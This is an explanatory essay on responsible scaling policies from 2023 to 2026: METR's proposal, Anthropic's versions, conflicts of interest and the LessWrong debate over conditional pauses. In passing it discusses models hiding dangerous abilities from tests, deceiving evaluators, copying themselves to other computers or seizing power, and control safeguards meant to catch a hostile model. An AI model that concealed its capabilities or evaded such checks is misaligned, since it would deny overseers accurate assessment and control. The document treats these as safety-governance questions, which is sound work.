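# How AI safety researchers' verdicts on responsible scaling policies changed, 2023 to 2026

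## What a responsible scaling policy is, and who has judged it

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a document in which a developer of advanced AI states which abilities would make a system too dangerous to develop or release under its current precautions, and what the company will do when a system reaches them. Scaling, the usual way to make such systems more capable, means training them with more computing power and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first RSP in September 2023. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR, then called ARC Evals, published its own account of what an RSP should contain the same month.

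Many people who work on catastrophic risks from AI hoped in 2023 that RSPs would make companies stop when necessary. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge to stop from its policy, and researchers have since argued about whether the pledge was ever as valuable as its admirers thought.

### What METR proposed

METR's definition, which the introductory website AISafety.info reproduces, has two halves. An RSP specifies the level of AI ability that a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures. It also specifies the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to go on, whether by offering the system to users or by making it more capable, until those measures improve. METR thought a good policy would cover five things:

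- Limits: which observations about dangerous abilities would show that further scaling is unsafe, or strongly might be.
- Protections: which aspects of the current safeguards are necessary to contain a catastrophe.
- Evaluation: how the developer will catch early warning signs of the dangerous abilities promptly.
- Response: whether the developer is prepared to pause if abilities pass the limits and it cannot improve its protections quickly.
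- Accountability: how outsiders can check that the developer is doing what it promised, and what keeps the developer from changing the policy in a rush or out of sight.

Such promises were later called "if-then commitments". Under them, if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place or delay. METR found the scheme promising mainly because people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become might still agree on what to measure and when to worry.

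### The parts of Anthropic's first version

Anthropic modelled its limits, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. In the company's summary, which AISafety.info quotes, ASL-1 covers systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covers systems with early signs of dangerous abilities. A model at this level might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but the instructions are too unreliable to use or add nothing to what a search engine provides. Anthropic placed its own 2023 models at this level. A system reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows low-level ability to act on its own. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above undefined because it considered such systems too far off.

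Anthropic added the term "capability threshold" to its policy in 2024, meaning a described level of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. In 2023 the thresholds were part of the definitions of the safety levels, and "ASL-3" could mean either a kind of model or the safeguards that such a model needs. Since October 2024 it has meant only the safeguards.

Nobody knows in advance exactly what a model will be able to do, so the rest of the policy depended on tests. Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", including during training, and every three months, to catch gains from later adjustments and added tools. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better methods, so an algorithm that gets the same result from half the computation counts as a doubling. The tests were also supposed to leave a sixfold safety buffer, so that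 a model would trigger a warning while it was still well short of the dangerous ability.

Suppose a model passes its tests at one unit of effective compute. If the tests work as designed, the dangerous ability lies beyond six units. The next test comes at four, so the company should get a warning before the model reaches that ability. This reasoning holds only if someone can estimate the sixfold buffer. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) still includes an admission from October 2024 that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence.

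The first version also gave some detail on testing. It set a figure of 1% of compute for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities so that testers do not mistake a badly prompted model for a weak one. Anthropic's yardstick for a model's ability to act alone was tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours.

Safeguards came in two kinds. Security measures protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's restrictions. Deployment measures stop ordinary users from getting dangerous help through the company's products. The 2023 text prescribed particular controls for ASL-3, but Anthropic later replaced most of them with descriptions of what the controls should achieve. In October 2024 Anthropic published plans for both kinds of safeguard. For deployment, it planned to vet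 customers who needed looser restrictions, run automatic classifiers on prompts and answers in real time, have a slower system review conversations afterwards, and quickly patch newly discovered ways around the restrictions. Its security plans included requiring several people to authorise any access to the weights and making that access temporary.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund on the blog of the research institute GovAI, describes Anthropic's pledge as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Such a conditional pause begins when a stated condition is met and ends when the safeguards are ready. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the whole policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy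 models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk below acceptable levels.

The pledge had an exception from the start. Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, provided that AI could help in the defence. Williams and Freund report a continuing dispute about how strong the commitment ever was, and they say the policy "implied" a pause. That word seems too weak for the 2023 text as they summarise it, though the company alone decided when the condition applied.

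Anthropic made one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, accountable for carrying out the policy. Its board of directors had to approve any changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the directors. Anthropic also promised to record changes publicly before they took effect, though outsiders had no vote on them.

### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. The dates below are the effective dates in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and they match the company's page of updates, which goes up to version 3.3.

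| Version | In effect from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, with safety levels, scheduled tests and the pledge to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | New capability thresholds, including one for AI that speeds up AI research; less prescriptive tests and safeguards |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | A further weapons threshold; the AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders no longer among the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
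| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite: pledge to pause removed; Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap added |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | AI research threshold clarified; explicit statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside review of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons revised |
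| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a Risk Report |

A Risk Report is Anthropic's periodic public assessment of the danger from its models. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is its public list of safety goals, which it does not treat as binding. Five of the nine versions of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy took effect within a five-month period in 2026. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of these documents, still listed version 3.4 as Anthropic's newest in November 2026.

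The date of an argument about "the RSP" matters because the October 2023 version included a provision for a pause and today's version does not. Two people can hold opposite views of "the RSP" because they are judging different versions, and they may agree about each one.

### The other companies

Anthropic's competitors have adopted policies of the same type under other names. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. The general terms for these policies are "frontier safety framework" and "frontier AI safety policy", where "frontier" means the most capable systems of the day.

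Much of the growth followed a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies. Four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that had published one, and Williams and Freund reached the same total in early 2026. A December 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the other eight signatories. Six, including the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had published no framework. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a policy for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

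According to Williams and Freund, these company frameworks have since served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, so a judgement about whether the frameworks work also applies in part to those laws.

### Who has judged them, and what they stand to gain

METR comes first among the judges because it designed responsible scaling policies. It has promoted the idea since 2023 and offers to help companies write their policies, so its reputation depends partly on how they turn out. It says that listing a company's policy does not mean endorsing it. Since October 2026 it has had a closer tie to Anthropic. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, describes an agreement under which METR independently assesses the company's models and safety practices. The agreement gives METR access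 that it could lose, but so far it has not kept METR quiet. In November, METR published a finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

The safety staff inside the companies know the most about how the policies work in practice, and they have the most money at stake. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, was an early defender who called RSPs "pauses done right". Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) put the combined holdings of its 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion. That is about $44 million each on average, though early staff presumably own far more than recent recruits. A long pause would probably cost these people a great deal, and a policy that makes a pause less likely protects what they own. This financial motive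 was weaker in 2023, when the company was worth a small fraction of its present value, so it explains less about the early enthusiasm than about the later defence.

Of the people whose arguments carry much weight in this debate, Holden Karnofsky has the most direct interest. He led the development of version 3.0, which removed the pledge, and wrote the most detailed public case for it. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its seven co-founders, each of whom held a stake worth more than $20 billion at the time of NPR's report. His interest does not refute his arguments, and Williams and Freund, who work outside the company, say they largely agree with Anthropic's justification for the change.

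Anthropic bars people with interests of this kind from serving as outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, or a family or romantic relationship with anyone who works there. By that standard, neither Karnofsky nor any employee with shares could review a Risk Report. But in the same document the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns, so an employee who comes to think badly of the policy is free to say so.

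The stock market listing adds another group with a financial interest. Legal experts told NPR that the pressures on a public company could cloud decisions that hurt its share price, such as delaying the release of a risky model. A conditional pause would be that kind of delay. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the seven directors, but the seven co-founders can dissolve it if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders joins them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described how founders and employees might join together to do this during a fight over a safety delay.

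Anthropic told investors in a filing of 10 November that it had met its AI research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) quotes the filing in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article.

Governance researchers, who study how institutions and laws might control AI, have mostly judged the text of the policies and compared companies with one another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and found commitments so vague that readers could hardly tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every best practice already in use somewhere would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. GovAI's writers are closer to the companies' own reasoning and more willing to accept it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is harsher, and says the frameworks of the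 five leading American developers, including Anthropic, have "weak teeth". The institute had organised a public call for a pause in AI development in March 2023, six months before the first RSP, so it started from a more demanding position than the policies took.

The sharpest verdicts come from safety researchers and commentators who had no part in writing the policies. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, led a public statement about the risks of Anthropic's work that appeared the day before the share listing. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, count more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. The center is campaigning, so its newsletter is not a neutral audit. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), published in his AI newsletter, responds to Anthropic's claim that it leads a "race to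 the top", in which its good example pulls competitors along. He accepts that this works in some cases, but argues that the standard at the top is still "woefully inadequate" and that Anthropic, by competing to build the most powerful systems, also pushes the others to build them faster.

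## The 2023 argument for conditional pauses and its first critics

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked AI developers to pause their largest training runs for at least six months, without tying the pause to any particular danger, but the developers carried on. That autumn METR and Anthropic proposed pausing only when tests found a specified danger. Safety researchers publicly debated this idea for about eleven weeks, from the publication of Anthropic's first policy to early December, mostly on the online forum LessWrong.

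The case for conditional pauses, as it appears in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) and in the posts that followed, rests on four claims:

- Tests can show that a dangerous ability is close before it arrives.
- People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on conditions under which a company should stop.
- A company that has pledged in writing to stop will hurry to finish its safeguards, so that it never has to.
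- Practices that companies adopt voluntarily can become the basis for law.

If all of these claims hold, the world gets much of the benefit of a pause without first settling whether a pause is necessary now. Critics objected to each claim within weeks.

### Three versions of the case

Hubinger's version was the boldest. He had helped to draft Anthropic's policy, and before joining the company he had worked for three years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI. LessWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), an index of the forum's posts on the subject, lists his under 14 October. Answering people who campaigned for a pause, he argued that anyone who wants one presumably has in mind a condition for ending it, and should push for companies to write that condition into an RSP. Someone with no such condition wants a stop, which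 he sympathised with but considered unrealistic for the time being. He thought the campaigners' demand was too vague for a company or a government to act on, whereas one company had already adopted an RSP.

Hubinger's plan would at first rely mostly on tests of what a model can do, because companies would not need to prove that a model too weak to seize power wouldn't try. Once models became strong enough to be a threat, companies would have to show that they understood a model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception, which nobody could do in 2023. If interpretability, the science of looking inside models, did not advance in time, companies would have to stop scaling and move their resources into it. Hubinger even thought that the best route to a complete stop was a responsible scaling policy with conditions that no company could meet.

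METR credits Paul Christiano, who then ran its parent organisation, the Alignment Research Center, with much of the intellectual content of RSPs. He was more cautious than Hubinger. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023), he wrote that AI developers were not prepared to work with very powerful systems and would eventually have to pause if their safeguards did not improve. In an ideal world, he thought, the safest course would be to pause immediately, but he considered continued development defensible because the current risk was fairly low, and only for developers with a good plan for noticing and reacting when it rose. He thought voluntary promises would probably never cover every company or come with adequate oversight, so he wanted the public to demand more than companies were likely to offer. He also said he would have significant reservations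 about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder.

Karnofsky, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, defended RSPs as a compromise. He put the risk of a world run by AI systems with the wrong goals at between 10% and 90% if AI capable of this arrived soon and on the current trajectory. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, governments would already be enforcing a global pause on making AI generally more capable and on producing the most useful chips. In that case, pauses with small steps forward between them might last for decades.

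He doubted that a campaign for this would succeed, and he feared it might lead to a flawed partial pause instead. Researchers might move to countries that had not paused. If a ban covered only large training runs, companies might keep accumulating chips and improving their methods, and progress would then be extraordinarily fast when the ban ended. He was unsure whether partial pauses would be better than none. He thought an American law that froze training runs at roughly their current size, with broad public support, would probably be good, but executive orders that the next administration was likely to overturn would be bad. He valued RSPs mainly because people with much lower estimates of the danger could support them too. That would establish that some conditions justify stopping, and people could revise the conditions later.

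All three men wanted regulation, and both Christiano and Karnofsky thought that a world united around reducing these risks would pause immediately. They disagreed with the pause campaigners mostly about what was achievable. A supporter could therefore stop supporting RSPs later without changing his mind about the danger from AI, if he came to think that companies would not keep such promises or that governments would do more than he had expected.

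### How much risk the policies might remove

Christiano estimated that a very good RSP, implemented effectively, could cut risk "perhaps" tenfold. He expected fairly strong signs of dangerous abilities to appear before a catastrophe, and thought realistic requirements would then lead companies to manage the danger or pause. In the same passage he granted that people could reasonably complain about private companies causing a 1% risk of extinction, so he seems to have assumed a starting risk of about 10%. He added that someone more pessimistic might think a risk of more than 10% would remain even if every developer had a very good policy.

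Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, gave a lower estimate in Habryka and Greenblatt (2023), *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a written conversation with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Greenblatt was arguing the optimistic side and agreed with most of Christiano's post, but he thought a reduction in risk of "maybe 5x" was more achievable. He also put the starting risk somewhat higher than Christiano did, so he did not expect RSPs to bring it down to 1%.

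Christiano's tenfold cut would remove 90% of the risk, and Greenblatt's fivefold cut would remove 80%. Both figures assume that companies adopt good policies and carry them out. If there is an even chance that they do, and the policies otherwise achieve nothing, the expected risk falls to 55% of its original level on Christiano's figure (half of 10% plus half of 100%) and to 60% on Greenblatt's. The two estimates are then close, and most of the remaining risk comes from cases in which companies do not follow through. The assumption that weak policies achieve nothing is too harsh for Christiano, who thought that even Anthropic's preliminary version reduced risk meaningfully. But he said his main concern was whether developers would adopt good RSPs and implement them effectively.

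Neither man showed a calculation behind his number, so little can be concluded from the difference. Reviewing the conversation later, Greenblatt wished he had said that AI companies probably would not pause unilaterally, and that the hope for voluntary RSPs had to lie in building consensus or motivating work on safeguards.

### Whether tests give warning in time

Hubinger's confidence in testing came from distinguishing capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, such as copying itself to other computers, from safety evaluations, which test whether it would ever try. He thought careful engineers could make capability evaluations reliable by fine-tuning the model, or giving it extra training on the task in question, so that a refusal or a lack of practice would not hide what it could do. He also expected most dangerous abilities to develop together,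 so a test for one would give warning of the others. Christiano put the chance that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%.

METR was more guarded. It added the condition that the tests be accurate enough, and it warned that researchers might not find measures that reliably catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms.

The most direct attack came from a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, Vaniver, in *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP*. Vaniver disclosed having friends at Anthropic and a financial interest in OpenAI. Vaniver argued that testing can prove that a model has an ability but never that it lacks one, yet Anthropic's scheme treats a failure to find an ability as evidence of its absence. Vaniver also thought that abilities might appear suddenly and was not convinced that Anthropic's testing schedule was tight enough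 to catch them. Anthropic had conceded part of this in the policy, stating that nobody can currently put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do.

A reader replied that this was an engineering problem, not a flaw in the basic idea. The reader argued that a company looking specifically for early signs of an ability should notice them, and can make a miss as unlikely as it wants by using more sensitive tests. That seems right, but more sensitive tests also cause the false alarms that METR had worried about. A company that has halted training several times for harmless models has a strong motive to loosen the test. A later review under *ARC Evals*, LessWrong's copy of METR's post, concluded that nobody knows how to write an RSP that is predictably neither far too aggressive nor very weak.

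In a long December analysis of the policies, Mowshowitz doubted that models' abilities grow smoothly with computing power. He also thought testers would focus on the escape routes they had already imagined. Anthropic's policy listed two sources of catastrophe, misuse and autonomous action, and the company described its early tests as incomplete.

Habryka raised the harder problem of ending a conditional pause, which needs its own test, separate from the one that starts the pause, to show that a model is safe. He argued that once billions of dollars depend on passing a benchmark, companies will work on it until they pass, whether or not the danger has gone. A commenter under *ARC Evals* similarly feared that developers would steer AI towards seeming less dangerous until it was too powerful or too widespread to stop.

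Greenblatt partly conceded the point. He maintained that evaluators could write reasonably good tests to rule out ASL-4 abilities, and that if developers scaled up in modest steps, a test could provide a warning while the chance of catastrophe was still below 1%. But he agreed that benchmarks for moving forward were very tricky, and he did not claim that his tests would hold up against heavy training to make a dangerous model look weak.

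Greenblatt's way around the problem was what he called control, meaning safeguards that would catch even a hostile model before it could do serious harm. He gave a 70% chance that researchers could make a good case that such safeguards would work for early models powerful enough to transform AI research. He thought control would reduce the risk three- to fivefold and might make the models half as useful. Habryka thought this would be much harder than Greenblatt expected, but they ran out of time before either could argue the point fully.

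### Agreement between people who disagree

METR aimed RSPs both at people who wanted a moratorium and at people who thought it too early to worry. Both groups can accept the same rule, because the first expects the tests to find danger and trigger a halt, while the second expects them to find nothing and let progress continue. Hubinger thought limits on future models were also easier for companies to agree to, because companies give up possible future profits more readily than revenue they already have. He added that people who doubt that language models will ever become dangerous have no reason to object to limits they expect never to apply.

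Some people worried about AI risk rejected conditional pauses. In October 2023, the British government asked seven companies to publish their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit. Nate Soares assessed six of the companies in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). He argued that the most advanced systems could not be scaled responsibly at that time, and that any technical progress towards AI smarter than humans carried an unacceptable risk. He wanted an indefinite pause. He gave all six companies an F, though he ranked Anthropic first and Meta last.

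Soares nevertheless called it a good first step for companies to start writing down the conditions under which they would pause. He objected that developers were scaling up by default, and that even the most conscientious had only vague conditions for stopping. He would have preferred them to promise not to scale any further unless they really needed to, and to list the signs that would show such a need. Both rules have an if-then form, but when test results are inconclusive, a company following Anthropic's rule keeps scaling, while one following Soares's rule does not.

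Habryka thought the name "responsible scaling policy" encouraged the same default, because he thought it implied that companies could scale responsibly, that the speed of scaling mattered most, and that an AI company should normally keep going. He proposed "conditional pause commitments" instead, and said he liked the underlying idea of a contract in which a company tells the public when it would stop and when it would resume. He also criticized METR's definition, pointing out that a policy can specify only what a developer claims it can handle safely, not what it is able to handle safely.

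Greenblatt agreed with both points, though he noted that the new name left out the safeguards. Christiano conceded that the existing name might be wrong if it gave people a false sense of security. Mowshowitz went further, saying no company had shown anything close to a responsible policy on which models it would train. He thought Anthropic had the makings of a responsible *deployment* policy, which is narrower. OpenAI had already chosen the name "Risk-Informed Development Policy" because abilities can jump without much increase in scale. Anthropic still uses the original name.

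Habryka's larger worry was that Anthropic's policy would quiet people pressing for a slowdown. Critics might leave the company alone while it built very dangerous systems, and AI safety leaders might support it, before anyone knew whether it would keep its promises. He said most people working on AI safety already worked at AI companies, and he expected to lose almost all his power to withhold endorsement within a few years, so he wanted to object at once. Greenblatt answered that people could withhold full endorsement and keep pressing Anthropic. He expected METR's staff, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and sincere people inside the company to hold it to account.

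Other critics thought that the advocates had misjudged the public. Readers of Christiano's and Karnofsky's posts said that surveys showed widespread hostility to the development of human-level AI, and that experts had assumed for so long that voters would not understand the problem that they had stopped checking. One reader doubted that public support for a pause would survive if it also covered chip production, which would hurt the stock market and destroy many jobs. Another warned Karnofsky that governments have limited attention for AI, and that RSPs might use it up on weaker measures than governments would otherwise have adopted.

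Karnofsky had anticipated part of this. He argued that if there is strong political support for tough rules, governments will treat the companies' policies as a minimum, and if there is not, getting conditional pauses into industry standards is a large gain. He also thought it wrong to oppose an improvement merely because people might mistake it for a solution. His argument works if RSPs do not affect the level of political support. Habryka and the critics who cited surveys thought they did, because they gave officials and safety researchers a reason to relax. No participant offered evidence on this point, which would have been hard to get in 2023.

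Vaniver questioned what anyone would gain by waiting for the tests. The hope was that humanity would use the time before and during the pause to prepare for advanced AI, but Vaniver was not sure that a model just short of ASL-3 would be much more useful for this than existing ASL-2 models. Karnofsky reported that some people thought further scaling was necessary for safety research, but he believed researchers could already learn a huge amount from current systems. On his own premises, then, the case for continuing to scale depended almost entirely on the difficulty of getting everyone to stop.

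### Whether a pledge hurries the safeguards

METR argued that an RSP makes a company decide which protective measures it needs most urgently and commits it to getting them right if it wants to keep scaling. Christiano thought Anthropic's policy reduced risk mainly by making this work more urgent and by making a pause more likely if the safeguards came too slowly.

The best evidence came from Anthropic's chief executive. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023), he advised other companies to turn the protocols in an RSP into product and research requirements, so that missing a deadline would directly affect their ability to train models and ship products on time. He said Anthropic's teams for security, interpretability, trust and safety, and red-teaming (attacking one's own systems to find their weaknesses) had greatly increased their hiring, and that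 otherwise they would have had no reasonable chance of finishing the ASL-3 safeguards before the company had an ASL-3 model. Amodei had spent 10–20% of his own time on the policy for three months, and a co-founder had spent half of theirs. This is a chief executive's account of his own company to an audience of governments, and he gave no hiring figures, but it is specific and nobody disputed it at the time.

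Some of the critics also saw merits in the policies. Vaniver thought the company showed real intent by committing to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Mowshowitz also welcomed the financial planning. Greenblatt liked written policies partly because they make it easier for employees to object internally or blow the whistle.

However, the pressure only works on safeguards the company has already named. In 2023 Anthropic had described what it needed for ASL-3, but for ASL-4 it had promised only to write the definition and tests before training ASL-3 models. Habryka called this an IOU on the decisions that mattered most. Greenblatt estimated that if ASL-3 had not arrived within two years, there was about a 60% chance that Anthropic would have produced ASL-4 tests and reasonably specific safeguards by then. Habryka roughly agreed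 with the number, but said he really disliked the other 40% of worlds, in which the policy had won the company support but led to nothing.

Christiano had listed the same provision among the policy's strengths, because it required the board to approve a definition of ASL-4 before the company scaled past ASL-3. Hubinger wanted RSPs to leave an explicit gap here because nobody knew what evidence would show that a model capable of taking over was safe. He hoped that the science would fill the gap in time. Whether leaving the gap seemed candid or evasive depended on what one expected Anthropic to do when it reached that point.

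Habryka saw the IOU as a symptom of a general problem with such documents. People wanted an RSP both to describe accurately what a company's leaders expected to do and to bind them. He argued that leaders who know they cannot take a promise back will avoid promising anything burdensome, so a binding document will not reflect what they really think about the trade-offs. Greenblatt thought a policy could contain firm commitments in some sections and tentative guesses in others, as Anthropic's did, and he considered it mostly an advantage that an RSP made it harder for a company to lower its standards. In an exchange with Hubinger, Habryka also argued that Anthropic could simply work through its ASL-3 security checklist and carry on without ever needing to pause.

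A deadline may lead a company to build its safeguards faster, but it may also lead it to require weaker ones, a difficulty the advocates said little about. Christiano touched on it when he wrote that having Anthropic's own board approve changes was much better than nothing, but that effective independent oversight would be better.

### From voluntary practice to law

METR described how company policies could lead to regulation. Within a few months, more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong first policy. Outsiders would compare the policies and find their weak points, while the companies gained experience running the tests. Eventually several companies would have policies they had tried in practice, and regulators could use those practices and hire the people who had carried them out. METR expected outsiders to seek higher standards than the companies set for themselves.

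Hubinger thought that governments are good at making a reckless minority do what most of an industry has already agreed to do. He also believed that political influence grows with use, citing the finding that American presidents who get laws through Congress tend to have more success with the next ones. He saw early commitments with acknowledged gaps as a first win of this kind. Amodei told the summit that RSPs were a prototype for regulation and not a substitute for it, though he did not want governments to copy Anthropic's text word for word into law. Despite his criticisms, Mowshowitz welcomed the companies' summit policies in *On the UK Summit* (2023) because outsiders could now see how responsible each company was being and could press governments to fix the policies or write them into law.

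The critics did not dispute the forecast that governments would borrow from the policies, but they feared which parts governments would borrow. One argued that companies in other high-risk industries have to show that their products are safe, whereas an RSP lets a developer continue until somebody finds signs of danger. If legislators copied that arrangement, regulators would have to prove the danger. A participant who otherwise defended Anthropic's approach agreed that the burden of proof should probably fall on those who wanted to scale, but hesitated because a company might need to scale to get the evidence of safety.

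Others doubted that the policies were a suitable model for law. A commenter under Christiano's post called them safety-washing and predicted that Anthropic would lobby governments to adopt a home-made framework in place of established risk management. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Simeon Campos, writing as simeon_c (2023), argued that RSPs lacked core components of basic risk management. A reader with experience of high-security biology laboratories told Vaniver that the comparison with biosafety levels was good, but that voluntary commitments could let politicians look busy.

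Soares thought that asking companies for policies was useful but that other government measures were more important. He wanted governments to limit the computing power available for training, track chips and stop the development of better ones. He also wanted them to appoint independent actuaries, the specialists who calculate risks for insurers, to estimate how much danger each company was causing. In principle, each company would then pay a premium to the people it put at risk. Soares wanted the actuaries because every company would say it was being careful enough, and he thought nobody should have to take its word.

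In response to these criticisms, METR edited its post on 26 October to say that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation. It explained that readers had worried the post might give the opposite impression. One critic told Karnofsky that they would have been less hostile to METR and Anthropic if both had been clear about this from the start.

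The advocates were right that voluntary practice would feed into regulation, as Williams and Freund's account of the Californian, New York and European laws confirms. This does not refute the critics, who also expected governments to copy the policies but objected to the burden of proof they would be copying.

### A model triggers the test before the safeguards are ready

Suppose that Anthropic, under its September 2023 policy, is training the next version of a model that showed no warning signs. Partway through training, at four times the effective compute of the earlier version, the new one triggers the test for help with biological weapons. The policy now requires ASL-3 security, which means that hackers and terrorist groups are unlikely to be able to steal the weights and that a state could do so only at significant expense. The security team needs another five months to meet that standard.

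Anthropic must pause the training and analyse the risk. If the analysts conclude that the test was too cautious, because the model would need more than six times as much compute to reach the dangerous ability, Anthropic can write new tests, have the board approve a change to the policy, and resume training. If they conclude that the model is close to ASL-3, training must wait until the required security is in place and the company has defined ASL-4. If the model has already reached ASL-3, Anthropic must lock down access to the weights immediately, and its chief executive and head of security must help to decide whether to delete them. Customers can keep using the older models throughout. Releasing the new model would require further safeguards, including a test in which world-class experts spend many dozens of hours trying to get dangerous help from it and fail every time.

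In this example the model is close to ASL-3, and the company waits for five months. Advocates would regard this as the scheme working. Amodei told the summit that the computing power available for AI was growing eightfold a year. At that pace a fourfold increase takes eight months, and growth from four units to six, the level above which the model would be dangerous, takes a little over two. Without the pause, the company could have a dangerous model nearly three months before it could protect the model. Training runs do not grow this smoothly, and better methods would shorten these times. Advocates would also say that a company able to foresee this would have hired its security staff earlier and avoided the pause.

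Vaniver expected trouble when a company discovers that a model has an ASL-3 ability, because the weights are already on its computers and it still has only ASL-2 security. If news of the pause leaks, thieves learn that the weights are worth stealing. Vaniver considered it safer to assume that an untested model belongs to the higher level. A reader replied that the safety buffer takes care of this. Vaniver answered that if researchers see a 10% chance that the next fourfold step will take them to ASL-3, it is not obvious whether they should go ahead. Anthropic did promise to forecast each model's abilities before training it, but only to inform its executives and board, and it said that the forecasts were not hard commitments.

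Mowshowitz thought that a company would find it easy to dismiss an alarm, because in the analysis that follows, the company itself decides whether its test was too cautious. He admitted that the opposite rule also had a drawback, since people who cannot cancel an alarm will try not to set it off.

If the model turned out to have passed the threshold already, Anthropic would revise the policy, for example by testing more often or more thoroughly. Mowshowitz thought this was inadequate because the buffers were meant to make such an overshoot impossible. An overshoot would show that the company did not understand how abilities grow, and he thought it should ideally stop scaling until it did. He was glad that the policy provided for locking down the weights, and wanted deletion to be automatic from ASL-4 upwards. If a model already on sale proved more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic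 would stop adding customers while it assessed the danger. Mowshowitz would have switched the model off first.

Soares thought the weak point was the pause itself. He did not expect the problems to be easy to fix, so the five months might become many years, with small research groups not far behind, and he asked what the plan would be then. METR had already partly answered this. If a company has exhausted every other way of preventing unacceptable risks from its competitors, including lobbying intensively for regulation, it might in some scenarios continue scaling, provided that it tells its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe. The company would at least be honest about the danger, but the dangerous model would still exist.

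Vaniver worried even about a pause that went smoothly, because the scheme might handle the step to ASL-3 well, persuade everyone that it worked, and then fail at the step to ASL-4. Hubinger hoped that governments would have made the rules compulsory by then. One reader told Hubinger that a company pausing on its own would face the same competitive pressure to resume scaling as it had faced to scale in the first place, and that it should have to prove its case for resuming to someone outside the company.

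## Whether danger thresholds can be defined and measured

The worked example in the last section assumed that Anthropic's tests could show when a model was close to ASL-3. Whether that is true depends on what the threshold describes. Anthropic's capability thresholds describe what a model can do, while a risk threshold describes how much expected harm is acceptable, such as a one in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. Two models with the same abilities can carry very different risks, because risk also depends on how many people can use the model, how many of them want to cause harm, and what other obstacles they face.

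### Campos's comparison with other dangerous industries

Campos's 2023 critique of RSPs was mainly that they lacked risk thresholds. He had worked on AI standards committees and spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, especially nuclear power. In those industries, he wrote, managing a risk means showing that it is below an acceptable level, so someone has to define that level. American regulators require reactor designs to keep the theoretical frequency of core damage to once in 10,000 years, utilities ask for once in 100,000 years, and the best plants reach about once in a million. Campos thought nobody could make such a claim about GPT-5, then still a future model, because engineers understand how reactors fail but not how language models fail, and he considered "we don't know" a failure of risk management.

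He set METR's outline of an RSP beside ISO 31000, a general guideline on risk management from the International Organization for Standardization.

| Step in ISO 31000 | Nearest part of METR's outline | What Campos found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Decide how much risk to accept | Limits | Any statement of likelihood, and so any argument that a model which passes the tests is safe |
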